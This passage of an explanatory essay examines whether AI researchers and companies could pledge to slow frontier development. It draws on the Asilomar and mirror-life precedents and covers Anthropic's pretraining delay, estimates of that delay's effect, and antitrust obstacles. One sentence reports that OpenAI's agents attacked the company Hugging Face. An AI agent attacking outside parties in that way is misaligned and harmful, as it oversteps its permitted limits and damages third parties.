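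The letter asked researchers to give up little, and only for a short time. Its signers included many of the people best able to do the experiments, so they were also restricting their own work, and few other laboratories had the skills. Stanley Cohen, another signer, supplied a ring of DNA that many laboratories needed, and asked recipients not to use it for certain hazardous experiments. The letter also proposed an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed there that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the restrictions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made such precautions a condition of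 its grants.

A more recent case, the warning against mirror life, helped to inspire the pledge proposed for AI researchers. Many molecules of life have a left-handed and a right-handed form. Natural organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each, and mirror life would use the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create such organisms, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of the 38, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that aim.

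Complying has required little sacrifice so far. The 38 thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, no company depended on selling them, and research on mirror-image molecules for medicines could continue. Researchers have some assurance because people who might have been first to make the bacteria have publicly stopped, and because the work would need money that funders can refuse. The call has no end date, and complying will be harder once a laboratory can make a mirror bacterium within months.

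AI researchers would find any of these arrangements harder to copy. The leading companies don't need a journal to use a discovery or a public funder to pay for it, and their business depends on the work that some of their employees want to slow. The biologists also had a narrow list of experiments to avoid, whereas a more efficient training method can improve both a medical model and a dangerous one. Someone would have to see the work inside each company, as the committee in 1940 saw papers before they were published.

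### What the companies have promised

In June 2026 Anthropic made something like a conditional pledge, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. As Felstead recounts, the company thought a credible pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Until they agree, no rival can know what it would have to do for Anthropic to stop.

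On 12 September the heads of rival companies went further, at least in tone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) traces their statements over nine hours. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later SpaceX's Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

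Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first, whatever the other companies did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They could tell outsiders whether a company was keeping its word, so they might eventually do for AI what the committee did for fission papers in 1940. Amodei reported that by November Anthropic had begun working with them. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction but announced no steps of their own that day.

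None of the four said how much he would slow down, or when. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that democracies could slow only by as much as their lead over China. The US government was even less willing to slow down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't.

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to the terms quoted in *Amodei Declares That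 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

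The delay may hurt Anthropic more than it slows the field. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research and the work of its rivals continue in the meantime.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a wait of this length would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who thinks AI development should stop altogether, first compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says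 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
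| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even so, a short wait repeated with every AI model delays progress more than a single longer pause in training, and it lets a company practice a rule that others could adopt.

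None of this assures researchers at other companies that the field will hold back. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will accept some delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which should make these researchers think it more willing to do its part. But they learned of the delay only after it had begun, Anthropic alone decides when it ends, and Amodei has ruled out the halt that some of them want. A researcher at OpenAI who would stop if Anthropic's staff stopped still has no promise from any of those staff that they will.

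### Whether competition law allows an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. According to Felstead, a court might well see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

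The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the companies sign a contract with each other. It is lower if each signs separately with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product. Felstead mainly worries that features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

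Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. A professional body of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

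On 18 September, six days after the leaders' statements, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. The statements were too vague to provide good assurance, but that vagueness may now help the companies in court, since it is hard to prove an agreement when nobody said what they would do.

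Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss certain safety matters, while Altman said OpenAI could start without one. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

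Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, partly because industries have long used safety as a cover for rules that restrict competition. Many would welcome guidance, such as a letter giving the Justice Department's view of a planned agreement. The letter would reassure companies about the department, but customers and state governments could still sue. A law that required companies to stop at a certain level of danger would largely solve the problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

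US antitrust law treats a pledge among employees differently from a pact among their employers. It generally exempts workers who together withhold their labour to protect their own interests, as in an ordinary strike. Courts might not extend this exemption to researchers who stop work to protect the public, and workers can lose it if they combine with businesses to restrain a market. Researchers who organise a pledge should therefore take legal advice and keep their employers out of it, even employers who agree with them.

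### What a researcher can do in the meantime

Whether or not anyone joins her, a researcher can usefully help develop ways to check what a data centre is training, or help outside evaluators understand her company's systems. Either makes it easier for companies to trust each other's promises. Anthropic made slowing down conditional on others verifiably doing the same, and the employees said in their July 2026 statement that the technical tools for pacing did not yet exist. This work is worth doing even if she is wrong about her colleagues, and it doesn't put her job at risk the way a walkout would.

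She can also press her employer to say exactly what it would do. A company that "would pause if others did" could name those others, the evidence it would accept and the length of the pause. Felstead's analysis suggests that the company should announce these conditions on its own rather than negotiate them with rivals. It also suggests consulting a lawyer first, because even an open invitation to competitors can carry legal risk. Employees at other companies could then ask their managers for a matching statement.

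A researcher can begin by telling her colleagues what her own condition for stopping is. They learn more from "I would stop for two months if a third of this team did" than from "I'm worried", and they can answer with conditions of their own. If she might have to act on her pledge, she should find out early how long her savings would last and what her contract and visa allow. Otherwise she may sign in good faith and then be unable to keep her promise.

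Senior people risk less than most by speaking out. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. When someone in his position says this, junior colleagues can raise the subject without seeming disloyal. They still can't tell from his statement whether he would stop work himself, so they should ask.

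A researcher who finds a dangerous method may be free to decide alone to withhold it, especially at a university, where no employer is waiting to use it. In 1940 physicists could withhold their results without losing credit, because journals recorded when they received each paper. A trusted institution could do the same for AI researchers by storing a sealed, dated description of the discovery. Withholding a method would help less if several other groups were about to find it too, but even a few months' delay might give people time to prepare a defence.

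If the researcher helps to start a pledge and hardly anyone signs, she learns this before giving up her job. People may have stayed away because they see little danger, fear for their visas, or don't trust the organisers, and the proposal's survey is meant to tell such reasons apart. The proposal adds that a failed pledge would be evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself. She could then work for a law that binds every company, which would not depend on her colleagues' willingness to go first.
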